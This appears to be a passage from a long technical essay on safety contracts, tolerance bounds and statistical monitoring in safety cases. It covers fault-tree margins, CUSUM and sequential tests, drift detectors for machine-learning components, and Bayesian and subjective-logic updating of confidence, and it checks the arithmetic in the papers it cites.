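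If a pump's value exceeds 0.00577, engineers call the contract broken and follow the link to the goal to re-examine. If a change leaves every assumption true, they can accept it without reworking the argument, but must still update the descriptions of the parts.

It's safer to write a bound as the highest value allowed than as an increase, because an increase also depends on knowing the starting value. The sample contract for the braking system allows the probability of a false failure report to increase "by" 0.000032304, but the accompanying table gives that number as the probability after the increase. An increase of that size would raise the probability of the top event to about 3.38 in 100,000, just over the limit of 3.3 in 100,000.

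Contracts can also be set at several levels of the tree and offer alternatives. For one channel of the brake computer, Jaradat and Bate guarantee a failure probability of at most about 0.001. The contract allows moderate increases in the failure probabilities of both the electronics and the power supply, or a larger increase in one if the other does not change. This gives designers more freedom than a single list of maxima and contains some changes within the channel.

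Assumptions 3 and 4 have no number, so a team that monitors only failure rates will not notice when they stop being true. Someone should also watch for parts that fail at the same time and for design changes missing from the tree.

### A factory vehicle

*Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, by Jaradat and Punnekkat, connects contracts to monitoring, using the example of an automated guided vehicle that carries materials around a factory where people also work. The top event is a failure to detect obstacles while moving. The vehicle has two lidars, so losing one is tolerable, but three basic events can each cause the top event alone: a failure of the control system, a fault in its power wiring, and the vehicle staying connected to an empty or faulty battery.

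The control system has a design failure rate of 4 × 10⁻¹³ per hour. The top event has a calculated probability of 7.36 × 10⁻⁸, against a limit of 10⁻⁷. If nothing else changes, the control system's failure rate can rise to 3.41 × 10⁻¹² per hour before the top event's probability exceeds its limit, and this rate is the maximum in the control system's contract.

The three components again share the margin, which is 2.64 × 10⁻⁸. If only one of them changes, the margin allows the control system to fail about 8.5 times as often as expected, the battery fault to double, or the wiring fault to rise by 60%. If all three reached these maxima together, the top event would be about 53% over the limit. The wiring has the smallest relative margin, but Jaradat and Punnekkat choose the control system to monitor as an illustration. They also rank components by how much the risk would grow if each were certain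 to have failed. The three are nearly tied on that measure, so it is a poor guide to which can drift least.

Their arithmetic deserves a check before anyone copies it. For a part with a constant failure rate λ, the probability of failing within a time τ is

q = 1 − e^(−λτ)

and solving this for the rate gives

λ = −ln(1 − q) / τ

The paper prints −ln(q) / τ instead. For the control system, the maximum q is 2.99 × 10⁻⁸ and τ is one year, or 8,760 hours. The correct formula gives 3.41 × 10⁻¹² per hour, which matches the paper's table, so the printed formula is probably a misprint. It would give about 0.002 per hour, or one failure every three weeks. A team that programmed it into a monitor would have a bound almost 600 million times too loose.

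The units also don't match. The standard's limit of 10⁻⁷ is a frequency per hour, but 7.36 × 10⁻⁸ is the probability of a failure within a year. The hourly rate for the top event is only 8.4 × 10⁻¹², about 12,000 times lower than the limit. The mistake is on the safe side here, but a bound that is far too tight would make people stop vehicles unnecessarily.

Even with correct units, nobody could measure rates this low. At 3.41 × 10⁻¹² per hour, a control system would fail about once in 33 million years. The monitoring program divides the number of failures by the hours of operation and flags the contract once the result reaches the maximum. In any real fleet, a single failure would trigger the flag, so the contract in effect allows no failures. The alarm threshold is also the same as the tolerance bound, so the program gives no warning before the estimated rate reaches the bound.

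### Conditions on the evidence

The probabilities in a fault tree come from tests, handbooks and field records, and they hold only under certain conditions. Jaradat and Punnekkat's contract for the control system assumes that it operates in an environment "similar" to the one where its failure rate was estimated. The team can check this assumption only if it defines how similar the environments must be. The conditions that come up repeatedly are the software version, the operating range, the age of the evidence and the distribution of the data.

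The software version needs no tolerance, but once it changes, the old result counts only if someone can show that the change doesn't affect it.

Age matters most for faults that stay hidden until a test. In Jahanian's example, each valve fails at a rate of 1.5 per million hours, and the operator tests it once a year. The average probability that a valve is broken is approximately λτ/2, where τ is now the time between tests, or about 0.0066. If the operator tests every two years, this probability doubles for each valve and roughly quadruples for the pair. The failure probability of the whole system rises from 4.5 to about 17 in 100,000, although the valves' failure rate has not changed. The interval between tests therefore needs its own bound, which can come from the same calculation as the bound on the failure rate.

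An operating range is harder to set for a component that learned its behaviour from data, because the conditions in which it is unreliable may not follow any obvious boundary. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) look for such conditions in a large set of road images. They sort the images into ten groups by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and check where an object detector makes mistakes. The detector is unreliable in two groups, clear nights on city streets with poor visibility in the image and a type of overcast daytime city scene. They exclude both groups from the conditions in which the car may use the detector, and write the result into a specification and a safety case.

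This is more useful than a general promise that the detector works in daylight, because an engineer can compare each new image with the specification. Even for the eight permitted groups, though, the safety case uses a missed-detection rate of about 23% of images. It also treats every miss of a stopped car as a crash, which is very pessimistic, since a real car would have many more images in which to detect the obstacle.

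Salvi and colleagues also tested monitors that try to predict the detector's errors within the permitted conditions. Two standard types did no better than a monitor that raised alarms at random. When Salvi and colleagues counted only misses that could lead to hitting a stopped car, their own monitor rarely raised a false alarm but prevented none of those misses. A neural network prevented most of them but raised false alarms on about 77% of the images, so a car using it would hardly ever drive itself.

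### Measuring distance from the training data

Another approach measures how far recent inputs are from the component's training data. A family of methods called SafeML does this with standard statistical distances. To compare the brightness of images, for example, an engineer can plot the share of training images darker than each brightness level, then draw the same curve for images from the last few seconds of driving. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If 10% of the training images but 60% of the recent images are darker than some level, the distance is at least 0.5.

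The user still has to choose how many images to compare and how large a distance to accept. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, propose a procedure for both and try it in a driving simulator. They calculate that a test needs 91 images to tell the training data from different data, and they raise this to 120, or four seconds of driving. To set the threshold, they start with the distance between the training data and the test examples that the model got wrong. For one of their models this was about 0.083 on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure, compared with 0.019 for the examples it got right. They then raise the threshold in small steps to see how many false alarms they can avoid without missing real failures.

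They found suitable thresholds for a moderate driving style, but for a dangerous one the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse. That is discouraging, because dangerous driving is presumably when people most need the monitor. The test was also easy, because it compared batches that the model got entirely wrong with batches that it got 80% right. It doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a drop from 80% to 60%, which is closer to what a tolerance bound has to catch. Choosing the threshold was still a challenge according to *Q-SafeML* (2025), even though a German standard on uncertainty in machine learning now cites the method.

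A distance from the training data can also feed into the risk calculation. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a line of automated vehicles that follow a leader and read speed limits from road signs. A monitor compares each image with the training data in red, green and blue separately, and treats the sign reader as unreliable if any of the three tests gives a p-value of 0.01 or less. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least this large if the image came from the same distribution as the training data. With three tests, up to 3% of ordinary images could trigger a false alarm. The result goes into a network of linked probabilities, together with the speed, the gap to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors. Depending on the network's output, the vehicle drives normally,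 slows down or falls back on a simpler form of cruise control.

But a distance is only a proxy for how often the component is wrong, which is what the case is about. A classifier may cope well with strange images and fail on ordinary ones. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets the tolerance on accuracy itself. The user chooses a margin, such as 5 percentage points, and the method tests whether accuracy on new data has dropped by more than that. The new data is unlabelled, so a second model uses the classifier's outputs to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct.

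The test starts from the assumption that accuracy has dropped too far. Unless the data show otherwise, the result is "inconclusive", even if the only reason is too few images. This seems the right default for a safety case, where the owner should have to show that old evidence still applies. In nearly 29,000 experiments on classifying land use, with the margin set to zero, the filter never approved a dataset on which accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, though it occasionally approved ones with smaller drops.

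The guarantee depends on the second model being well calibrated on the new data, but a change in the data can make its calibration worse. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample from time to time and correcting the margin. Suppose the second model overestimates accuracy by 2 points on the new data and by half a point on the original test data. The 1.5-point difference reduces a margin of 5 points to 3.5. Pouget and colleagues also warn that the method concerns average accuracy and doesn't address safety-critical uses, where a few terrible errors can matter more than the average. A detector could keep its overall accuracy while getting much worse at detecting wheelchairs. A safety team would need separate margins for the cases it worries about most, and enough data on each.

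### Where the calculation breaks down

Multiplying q1 by q2 is correct only if the pumps fail independently. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) describes independence as an intrinsic feature of fault trees, but *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2023) notes that it doesn't always hold. If just 1% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood, the probability that cooling fails rises by 0.00005, to about 0.000125. This puts the system over its limit, although each pump fails exactly as often as before. Analysts can add the flood to the tree as a basic event, but they have to think of it and estimate its probability.

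Timing can make parts dependent too. The 2015 paper warns that combining the average probabilities of basic events doesn't give the average probability of the top event. If a technician tests both of Jahanian's valves on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. The average probability that both are broken is then about a third higher than the product of their individual averages. In the cooling system, an error that large in the top event's probability would use up the whole margin. Testing the valves at different times of year would reduce the error.

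Tolerances are harder to set for software and learned components. Engineers can look up or measure how fast a pump wears out, but software fails when it receives an input it handles wrongly, and an identical backup will probably fail on the same input. Arshadizadeh and colleagues argue that traditional safety assessment, which relies on design documents or code, suits learned components badly because their behaviour comes from data. The failure rate of such a component depends on how often it meets difficult inputs, so it can change as soon as the vehicle moves to another city.

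The fault tree still has some use here because the formula for the maximum, (limit − b) / a, doesn't contain the component's current failure probability. If software took over the valve's job, the maximum failure probability the design could tolerate would still be 0.000075, provided that the software's failures were independent of the pumps'. Engineers could use that number as a requirement even if they had no credible estimate of how the software would perform, but without such an estimate they couldn't calculate a relative margin.

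The tree may also be incomplete. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues point out that people traditionally build fault trees by hand and check them by expert judgement, and that good data are hard to collect. An event missing from the tree has no probability and no contract. In the cooling system, a forgotten cause of failure with a probability of 0.000025 would use up the entire margin, and the valve's contract would still allow the valve to get worse. This is the best reason to keep part of the margin in reserve, although nobody can calculate how large a reserve would cover the forgotten causes.

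## Deciding from limited data that a bound has been crossed

A tolerance bound limits a true rate, such as 1 event per 10,000 hours, which nobody can observe directly. Operators see a count of events, which varies by chance from month to month even when nothing has changed. They therefore also need an alarm threshold, the count at which someone must act. The monitoring program for the factory vehicle used one figure for both, which works only when there is enough data that chance hardly matters.

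A false alarm is an alarm that sounds while the true rate is within the bound. A missed change is a period in which the true rate is over the bound and no alarm sounds. If monitoring continues, an alarm will usually sound eventually, so engineers also calculate the detection delay, the average time between the change and the alarm.

### Two events a month

Suppose that a claim allows 1 event per 10,000 hours and the fleet runs 20,000 hours a month. If the true rate is exactly at the bound, the fleet will have 2 events in an average month. When events are independent, the probability of k events in a month with an average of m is given by the Poisson formula:

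P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With m = 2, the probability of 6 or more events in a month is 1.66%, so an alarm set at 6 goes off falsely about once every 60 months. If the rate doubles, m is 4 and the monthly probability rises to 21.5%. The alarm then takes about 4.7 months on average to go off, and has a 5% chance of missing the doubled rate for a whole year.

Moving the threshold changes both figures:

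| Alarm at | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the rate doubles | Average delay if the rate triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 events | 19 months | 2.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 6 events | 60 months | 4.7 months | 1.8 months |
| 7 events | 221 months | 9.0 months | 2.5 months |
| 8 events | 912 months | 19.6 months | 3.9 months |

Each extra event required for an alarm makes false alarms three or four times rarer and roughly doubles the time needed to notice a doubled rate. The right number depends on the response to an alarm. Five seems reasonable if an engineer spends an afternoon reading logs, but the operator will probably want 7 if the fleet is grounded.

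An alarm at 6 requires an observed rate three times the bound, so it can't warn before the bound is crossed. Early warning is possible only if the system normally runs well inside the bound. If the usual rate is 1 event a month, half of what the claim allows, an alarm at 4 would go off falsely about once in 53 months and would detect a rise to the bound after about 7 months on average.

The calculation depends on the Poisson model, which the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses in its example of unintended emergency braking. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list the model's assumptions: events practically never coincide, their expected number is proportional to the distance driven, and they are independent. Real events often come in clusters, because one foggy morning can affect many vehicles. If the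 fleet's events always came in pairs, with the same average of 2 events a month, the alarm at 6 would go off falsely about once a year instead of once every five years.

### After a clean record

When a fleet has had no events at all, there is a simple formula for how high the true rate could still be. The probability of no events in T hours at a rate r is e^(−rT). This falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so with 95% confidence

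r ≤ 3 / T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim of at most one event per million hours, a fleet needs 3 million hours without an event. At 20,000 hours a month, that takes twelve and a half years. If one event happens in that time, the fleet needs about 4.7 million hours in total.

A clean record over a shorter period is weak evidence, as in the taxiing example. The same problem is larger for cars with more automation. Betschinske and colleagues note that if engineers derive the test distance for these cars as they do for driver-assistance systems, it is too long to drive. They reviewed ways of shortening the tests and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

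Accident rates were the traditional measure of safety in aviation until, decades ago, accidents became too rare for the rates to be useful. Verstraeten, Roelen and Speijker (2014) describe this change in *Safety performance indicators for system of organizations in aviation*. For chemical plants, Bellamy and Sol (2012) likewise conclude in *A literature review on safety performance indicators* that following safety over time requires counting more frequent events.

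Counting near misses can reveal a crossed bound much sooner than counting accidents. Suppose that one near miss in 1,000 becomes an accident. A target of one accident per million hours then allows one near miss per 1,000 hours, or 20 a month for this fleet. An alarm set at 31 near misses in a month would go off falsely about once in six years, and it would catch a doubled rate in the first month more than nine times in ten. If the fleet counted only accidents, it would wait about two years, on average, for the first one at the doubled rate.

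This works only if the ratio of 1,000 to 1 is right and stays the same. Bellamy and Sol found that researchers had not yet established significant quantitative relationships between indicators and major accidents. Bellamy and Sol also recommend looking for new indicators or tighter tolerances when an indicator never leaves its tolerances. That seems sensible, since such an indicator may be unable to detect the problem.

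### Looking at the data again and again

A statistical test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single look at the data. If someone applies the test to each month's new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. If each look instead tests all the data collected so far, the chance grows more slowly because the looks share data, but it still reaches about 19% after ten looks. With either method, the chance approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

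False alarms also add up across indicators. A team with 20 independent indicators, each of which gives a false alarm once in 60 months, will get one about every three months. The figures in the table above already allow for monthly looks, because they are average times rather than error rates for a single test. But a monthly count is crude because it ignores data from earlier months.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the excess. If x is this month's count,

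new score = max(0, old score + x − k)

and the alarm goes off when the score reaches a limit h. The allowance k lies between the acceptable average and the one to be detected. For averages of 2 and 4, the best value is (4 − 2) / ln(4/2), or about 2.9, which rounds to 3. Suppose that h is 5 and the counts in four successive months are 4, 5, 3 and 5. The score goes from 1 to 3, stays at 3 and then reaches 5, so the alarm goes off although no month had 6 events.

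With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 190 months and detects a doubled rate after about 5.2 months. The monthly alarm at 7 has a similar false-alarm rate but takes 9 months to detect the doubling. A CUSUM is most useful for modest, lasting increases, which practical drift tends to produce.

Achieving the intended false-alarm rate depends on knowing how the data normally vary. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, simulated a CUSUM that monitors the errors of an AI model in a mobile phone network. They estimated the normal variation from 100 periods of calibration data and set the alarm limit with a standard formula. In 22 of 135 set-ups, false alarms were more frequent than intended, in the worst case about five times as frequent. The errors had more extreme values than the formula assumed. A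 limit that allowed for these extremes reduced the number of failing set-ups to 7, and doubling the calibration data left none. However, in the run they examined, detection typically took about a fifth longer.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, is for a question that needs a single answer, such as whether a repaired system is back within its bound. It compares two rates, here r₀ = 1 and r₁ = 2 per 10,000 hours. After N events in T hours, the score is the logarithm of how much better r₁ explains the data than r₀:

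score = N × ln(r₁ / r₀) − (r₁ − r₀) × T

The test ends in an alarm if the score reaches ln((1 − β) / α), and clears the system if it falls to ln(β / (1 − α)). Here α is the chance of a false alarm and β is the chance of wrongly clearing a system at the higher rate. If both are 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94. The test clears a system with no events after about 29,000 hours, or a month and a half. If events occur, it takes roughly three and a half months if the rate has doubled and a little over four if the rate is at the bound.

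The test ends once it clears a system, so it will miss any later change. A CUSUM avoids this by never clearing a system. It is in effect the same test with the lower limit removed and the score reset to zero whenever it would go negative.

### Bounds that hold at every look

Wald's test needs a specific alternative, such as a doubled rate. A newer family of methods needs only the bound itself and works even if conditions keep changing. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe one as a series of bets against the claim. The bettor starts with a stake of 1, and after each checked case the stake is multiplied by

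1 + λ × (z − ε)

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct result, ε is the error rate that the claim allows, and λ is the size of the bet, which must be chosen before the result is known. The alarm goes off when the stake reaches 1/δ. If the claim is true, the chance that this ever happens is at most δ, however often anyone looks.

Suppose the claim allows 5% errors, λ is 1 and δ is 5%, so the alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20. A correct result multiplies the stake by 0.95 and an error multiplies it by 1.95. At exactly 5% errors, the average multiplier is 1, so the bettor expects no gain. At 10% errors, the stake tends to grow and reaches 20 after roughly 145 cases. Five errors in a row at the start would also trigger the alarm.

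A long run of good results delays the alarm. If the first 200 cases have a 2% error rate, the stake shrinks to about 0.0006, and a later rise to 10% would take roughly 500 cases to detect instead of 145. Resetting the stake to 1 every quarter limits the delay, but each quarter then has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

Confidence sequences give the same kind of protection to an estimate. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one look, while a confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them do. The price is that each interval is wider. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use one to decide whether a model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance ε since approval. Their alarm goes off when

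L > U + ε

where L is the lower end of the confidence sequence for the average error rate since deployment, and U is an upper bound on the original error rate. A simple version of U is the error rate in n test cases plus √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The second term can be larger than the tolerance. With 1,000 test cases and δ = 5%, it is 3.9 percentage points. If the model made errors in 5% of the tests and the tolerance is 2 points, the alarm cannot sound until the lower bound exceeds 10.9%. Zhang and colleagues use a sharper formula, but under any formula, a small test before approval makes it harder to prove later that performance has got worse. Because L concerns the average since deployment, a good early record delays this alarm too.

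### Alert levels in aviation

Airlines and aviation authorities commonly use a much simpler rule. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, describes it in the fourth edition of its *Safety Management Manual* (2018). An operator calculates the mean and standard deviation of an indicator's past values, then sets alert levels one and two standard deviations above the mean. Higher levels can call for more urgent action by more senior managers. ICAO still follows this edition on its website, where it adds that Annex 19, the international standard on safety management, does not require trigger levels for every indicator.

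The rule needs no model of accidents and anyone can calculate it in a spreadsheet. It also adapts to how much an indicator normally varies, but the manual points out that a more volatile history therefore usually leads to a higher, "more generous" trigger.

ICAO's worked example, *Alert levels calculation*, uses yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the three alert levels, set one, two and three standard deviations above the mean, are 3.5, 4 and 4.5. Two of the four ordinary years were at the first level, and four values are far too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

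The alert levels are less reliable when counts are small. For a fleet that averages 2 events a month, the standard deviation is 1.41 and the three levels are crossed at 4, 5 and 7 events. The third level then gives a false alarm about once in 221 months, rather than the once in about 740 expected from the normal distribution that people usually assume. With rarer events, the rule stops working. If there was one event in the past 12 months, the third level is 0.91 events a month, so a single further event crosses all three levels. If there were none, all three levels are zero. An operator with counts this small would do better to use a threshold from the Poisson formula.

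A gradual rise can also be missed, because it raises the mean and the standard deviation along with the latest value. If an operator recalculates the levels each month from the previous 12 months, the latest value in a perfectly steady rise is always 1.88 standard deviations above the mean, so it never reaches the second level, however long the rise continues.

Finally, crossing an alert level based on past performance shows only that something is unusual. An airline with a bad record will have high alert levels. Guidance from the TCAA, Tanzania's aviation regulator, nevertheless treats the alert level as the line between acceptable and unacceptable numbers of occurrences in a given period. This confuses an alarm threshold with a tolerance bound, which has to be based on the risk that the case allows.

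### When the right answer arrives late or never

All these methods work only if someone can count the errors. With an AI component, the correct answer may come months later, as when a biopsy confirms a diagnosis, or never. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, therefore describes error-based monitoring as better suited to periodic audits than to real-time use.

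Many teams monitor the inputs instead, using drift detectors that, like SafeML, compare recent data with the training data, but these also give false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 daily checks on census data in which nothing had changed. The population stability index, which compares histograms and is popular in credit scoring, gave an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on none with 300. This happens because, with ten bars in the histogram and n records, the index averages about 9/n even when nothing has changed. For 50 records that average is 0.18, close to the customary alarm threshold of 0.2.

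The other four detectors rarely gave false alarms with 200 records or more, but one of them missed nearly all the real changes. Singh reports that a correction for multiple tests greatly reduced the false alarms of three detectors, but the detailed tables have the same counts with and without it. So the figures for the histogram index are more convincing than the advice on corrections.

Detectors that monitor a stream of known errors can be just as hard to tune. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to tune several standard detectors to give no false alarms on unchanging data. Two gave false alarms at every setting tried, and a third avoided them only at the expense of missing every change in one of the test streams.

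Input drift is also only a proxy for error. Darabi and colleagues could measure how good a proxy it is because their simulation included the right answers. They compared two drift detectors with a monitor that hides some known reference signals from the model and checks how well the model reconstructs them:

| What the monitor watches | Alarms when errors had risen by half or more | Alarms when errors had risen by a fifth or less |
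|---|---|---|
| Errors on hidden reference signals | 82% | 9% |
| Activity inside the model | 58% | 34% |
| Inputs | 38% | 31% |

The input detector was barely more likely to give an alarm when the model was failing than when it was fine. Averaging over five periods improved the error monitor's alarm rates to 96% when the model was failing and 8% when it was fine, but raised the drift detectors' alarm rate in harmless conditions above 50%.

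*The Geometric Canary* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting a rank correlation of about 0.93 between the drift in language models' internal representations and their loss of accuracy. But its experiments created the drift by adding noise to the models, and more noise nearly always does more damage. In operation, the inputs can change in ways that leave the errors unchanged, and the drift detectors failed in those cases.

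A monitor can estimate error accurately and still measure the wrong kind of error. When Darabi and colleagues used their monitor to switch between the AI model and a conventional method, the average estimation error fell, but the phone network lost 33 to 39% of its data blocks, compared with 16 to 17% for the conventional method alone. The AI model's errors were smaller but of a kind the receiver handled badly. A monitor that focused on that kind of error reduced the loss to about 20%.

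### Estimating errors without labels

Some methods try to estimate the error rate itself from unlabelled data. The model's own confidence is an unreliable guide, because deep networks tend to be overconfident. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) corrects the confidence separately for each type of answer, which matters when some answers are rare. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most estimates from its better method were within 0.1 (10 percentage points) of the true error rate. Such estimates can reveal a collapse in performance but are too imprecise to check a tolerance of 2 percentage points.

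These estimators commonly assume that the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. If a city changes what a road marking means, the camera images look the same, so a method that uses only images cannot detect that the car now misinterprets the marking.

The method in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), like the suitability filter of Pouget and colleagues, uses a second model to assess the first. Its second model only has to separate the worst errors from the rest, without predicting their size. Both methods share the weakness that a change in the data can make the second model unreliable too.

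Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, test whether a model for tabular data can be retrained to contradict its own answers on a new batch while staying right on a small labelled set. On familiar data the two aims conflict. If the model can do both, it was probably unsure about the new batch, and the monitor raises an alarm. Across 14 datasets, this method matched or beat other detectors at catching harmful changes and gave fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The theory is weaker than the results, because the condition for guaranteed detection did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they estimated it. The limit on false alarms also requires settings fixed in advance, but the main comparison used data known to have changed to help choose one.

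The most dependable approach is to pay people to check a small random sample, and to use a model's judgements to get more out of it. Zhang and colleagues combine the two as follows:

estimated error rate = rate according to the judge model on unchecked cases + average correction from the checked cases

Suppose a judge model marks 4% of 1,500 answers as wrong. On 100 other answers, it marks 5 as wrong, while people who check the same 100 find 7 wrong. Adding the difference of 2 percentage points to the 4% gives an estimate of 6%. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

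Zhang and colleagues tested this on a language model that answered questions, with one human-checked answer and 15 unchecked ones at each step. The error rate passed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a method using only the checked answers did so at about step 530. In an image test, the error rate passed its limit at step 600. The two methods raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800 respectively, while a method without labels raised none before the test ended. Better judges led to earlier alarms, and the strongest brought the average alarm in the language test forward to step 450.

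These gains are modest, and the delays are long considering that Zhang and colleagues accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm. Detection speed still depends mostly on how many answers people check. A drift detector can help by showing when to check more, as long as the team also keeps checking a random sample when the detector raises no alarm. Otherwise the team will miss errors on ordinary-looking inputs.

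## Revising confidence in a claim as data arrive

An alarm shows the owner of a case which claim to look at, but not how much less to believe it or how far the risk of an accident has risen. A year of good results without an alarm should also raise confidence somewhat. Denney and Pai deal with this by updating the probabilities in a risk model. Herd and Heinemann give each claim explicit amounts of belief and uncertainty. A group of researchers centred on City, University of London calculates the least confidence that the data support, given only the beliefs an assessor can defend. These methods can give very different answers from the same data.

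### From one barrier to the risk of an accident

Denney and Pai start with a bow-tie diagram, which traces how threats lead to accidents. Threats are on the left, the hazard is in the middle and consequences are on the right, with barriers (safeguards) on the lines between them. In the taxiing example, one threat is a controller that steers the aircraft off course, and another is a centreline that the camera can't see. The hazard is that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline, and the consequence is that it runs off the side of the runway. One barrier on the left is perception failover, the function in goal G2 that drops a bad position estimate. Emergency braking is on the right because it acts after the aircraft has strayed.

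Each threat has a probability, and each barrier has an integrity, which is the probability that it works when needed. The model combines these to calculate the probability of the accident. Engineers compare that probability with the target level of safety, the highest acceptable probability of an accident per unit of operation. In the example, the target is one runway excursion per million taxi operations.

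To update a barrier's integrity, Denney and Pai use a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability with two numbers, here the counts of successes and failures. Failover worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its distribution is Beta(24, 8), with a mean of 0.75. The operators then relax it, and it fails in 4 of 10 operations. Bayes' rule simply adds the new counts:

Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12), mean = 30/42 = 0.714

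Denney and Pai also raise the probability of a hidden centreline from 5% to 6.7%. With both changes, the probability of an excursion goes from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000. They express this as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = current probability / approved probability = 2.39 / 1.60 = 1.49

A team can calculate the ratio at regular intervals and fit a line through the results. A rising line suggests practical drift.

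When the operators also relax emergency braking, its integrity falls to about 0.96 and the probability of an excursion rises to 2.4 in 10,000. Denney and Pai define the risk ratio relative to the approved baseline, which makes it 15. They report about 10, which is the ratio to the probability after the first relaxation. The choice of baseline matters because a team that resets it after every change will see only a series of smaller increases.

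### Checking the taxiing figures

The numbers are illustrative, but anyone who adopts the method will be tempted to copy the choices behind them too. The indicator for failover allows at most 2 failures in 10 operations. A barrier that still works 75% of the time, as it did in the tests, would exceed that limit in 47% of batches of 10. Denney and Pai chose the limit to correspond to an integrity of about 0.825, one standard deviation above the test result, but even a barrier that good would exceed it in about 25% of batches. They treat the four failures as the effect of relaxing the barrier, but an unchanged barrier would fail four or more times in 22% of batches.

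The relaxed barrier accounts for less than half of the increase in risk. Failover's estimated failure probability rose by a factor of 1.14, while the probability of a hidden centreline rose by a factor of 1.33. If the probabilities multiply along each path of the diagram, relaxing failover would by itself give a risk ratio of only about 1.13. The rest of the increase comes from a change in the operating environment, not practical drift.

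The factor of 1.33 is also doubtful. Denney and Pai infer that the centreline was hidden on four operations from the four failover failures. But failover can't succeed unless it is needed, either. If its six successes were real, the centreline was hidden on all ten operations, and the risk ratio is about 2.1. If the centreline was hidden on only four, failover failed every time it was needed, and the ratio is about 1.7. An indicator for a safeguard therefore has to count the occasions when the safeguard was needed, which may be far fewer than the operations.

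On Denney and Pai's figures, the approved baseline also misses the target they assume it meets. They suppose that 10% of taxi operations take place in these conditions, so they convert the overall target of one excursion per million operations to one per 100,000 for this scenario. The baseline of 1.6 per 100,000 is 60% above that. The scenario target is itself too generous, because a million operations would include 100,000 in these conditions, and a single excursion among them would use up the allowance for the whole million. The baseline would therefore miss the overall target even if the other 90% of operations carried no risk.

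A risk ratio measured from the baseline can't show whether the risk meets the target, since a ratio of 1 means only that the risk hasn't changed. Reporting the ratio of the risk to the target as well would be sensible. In this scenario, that ratio would be 1.6 at approval, 2.4 after the first relaxation and 24 after the second.

Linking each barrier to the probability of an accident improves on an indicator that only marks a claim as broken. The main thing missing is uncertainty, because the prototype software passes only the means through the model. The drop from 0.75 to 0.714 therefore looks like a definite change, although each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Denney and Pai plan to pass the full distributions through instead.

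### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A mean of 0.75 looks the same whether it comes from 32 tests or 3,200. Herd and Heinemann keep the amount of evidence visible by using subjective logic, in which an opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1. After r observations in favour of the claim and s against it,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

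With no observations, the opinion is all uncertainty. The constant 2 is conventional, and a larger number would make uncertainty shrink more slowly. The construction-cone detector's 2,440 test results give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty by hand because they don't know how good the test data were.

During simulated driving, the monitor groups camera frames into windows of ten. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within range. A window with no violations gives a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. One violation lowers belief to 0.75 and raises disbelief to 0.08.

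The update has two steps. The method first pools the counts from the window with the earlier ones, much as Bayes' rule would. It then applies a penalty, using an operator that Herd, Kelly and colleagues devised for handling defeaters. The penalty turns part of the belief into disbelief and leaves the uncertainty alone. On the simplest reading of the description,

new belief = pooled belief × (1 − disbelief from the window)

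Herd and Heinemann depart from Bayes' rule on purpose. They regard a violation as a safety-critical signal that needs prompt action, and a clean window as weak evidence that should add up slowly. After 2,440 test results, Bayes' rule would hardly react to one bad frame, as belief would go from 0.9558 to 0.9555. With the penalty it drops to 0.88, which a safety manager would notice. It would then take about 440 clean windows to get back to the starting level. (These figures leave out the uncertainty added by hand, which would make belief recover faster.)

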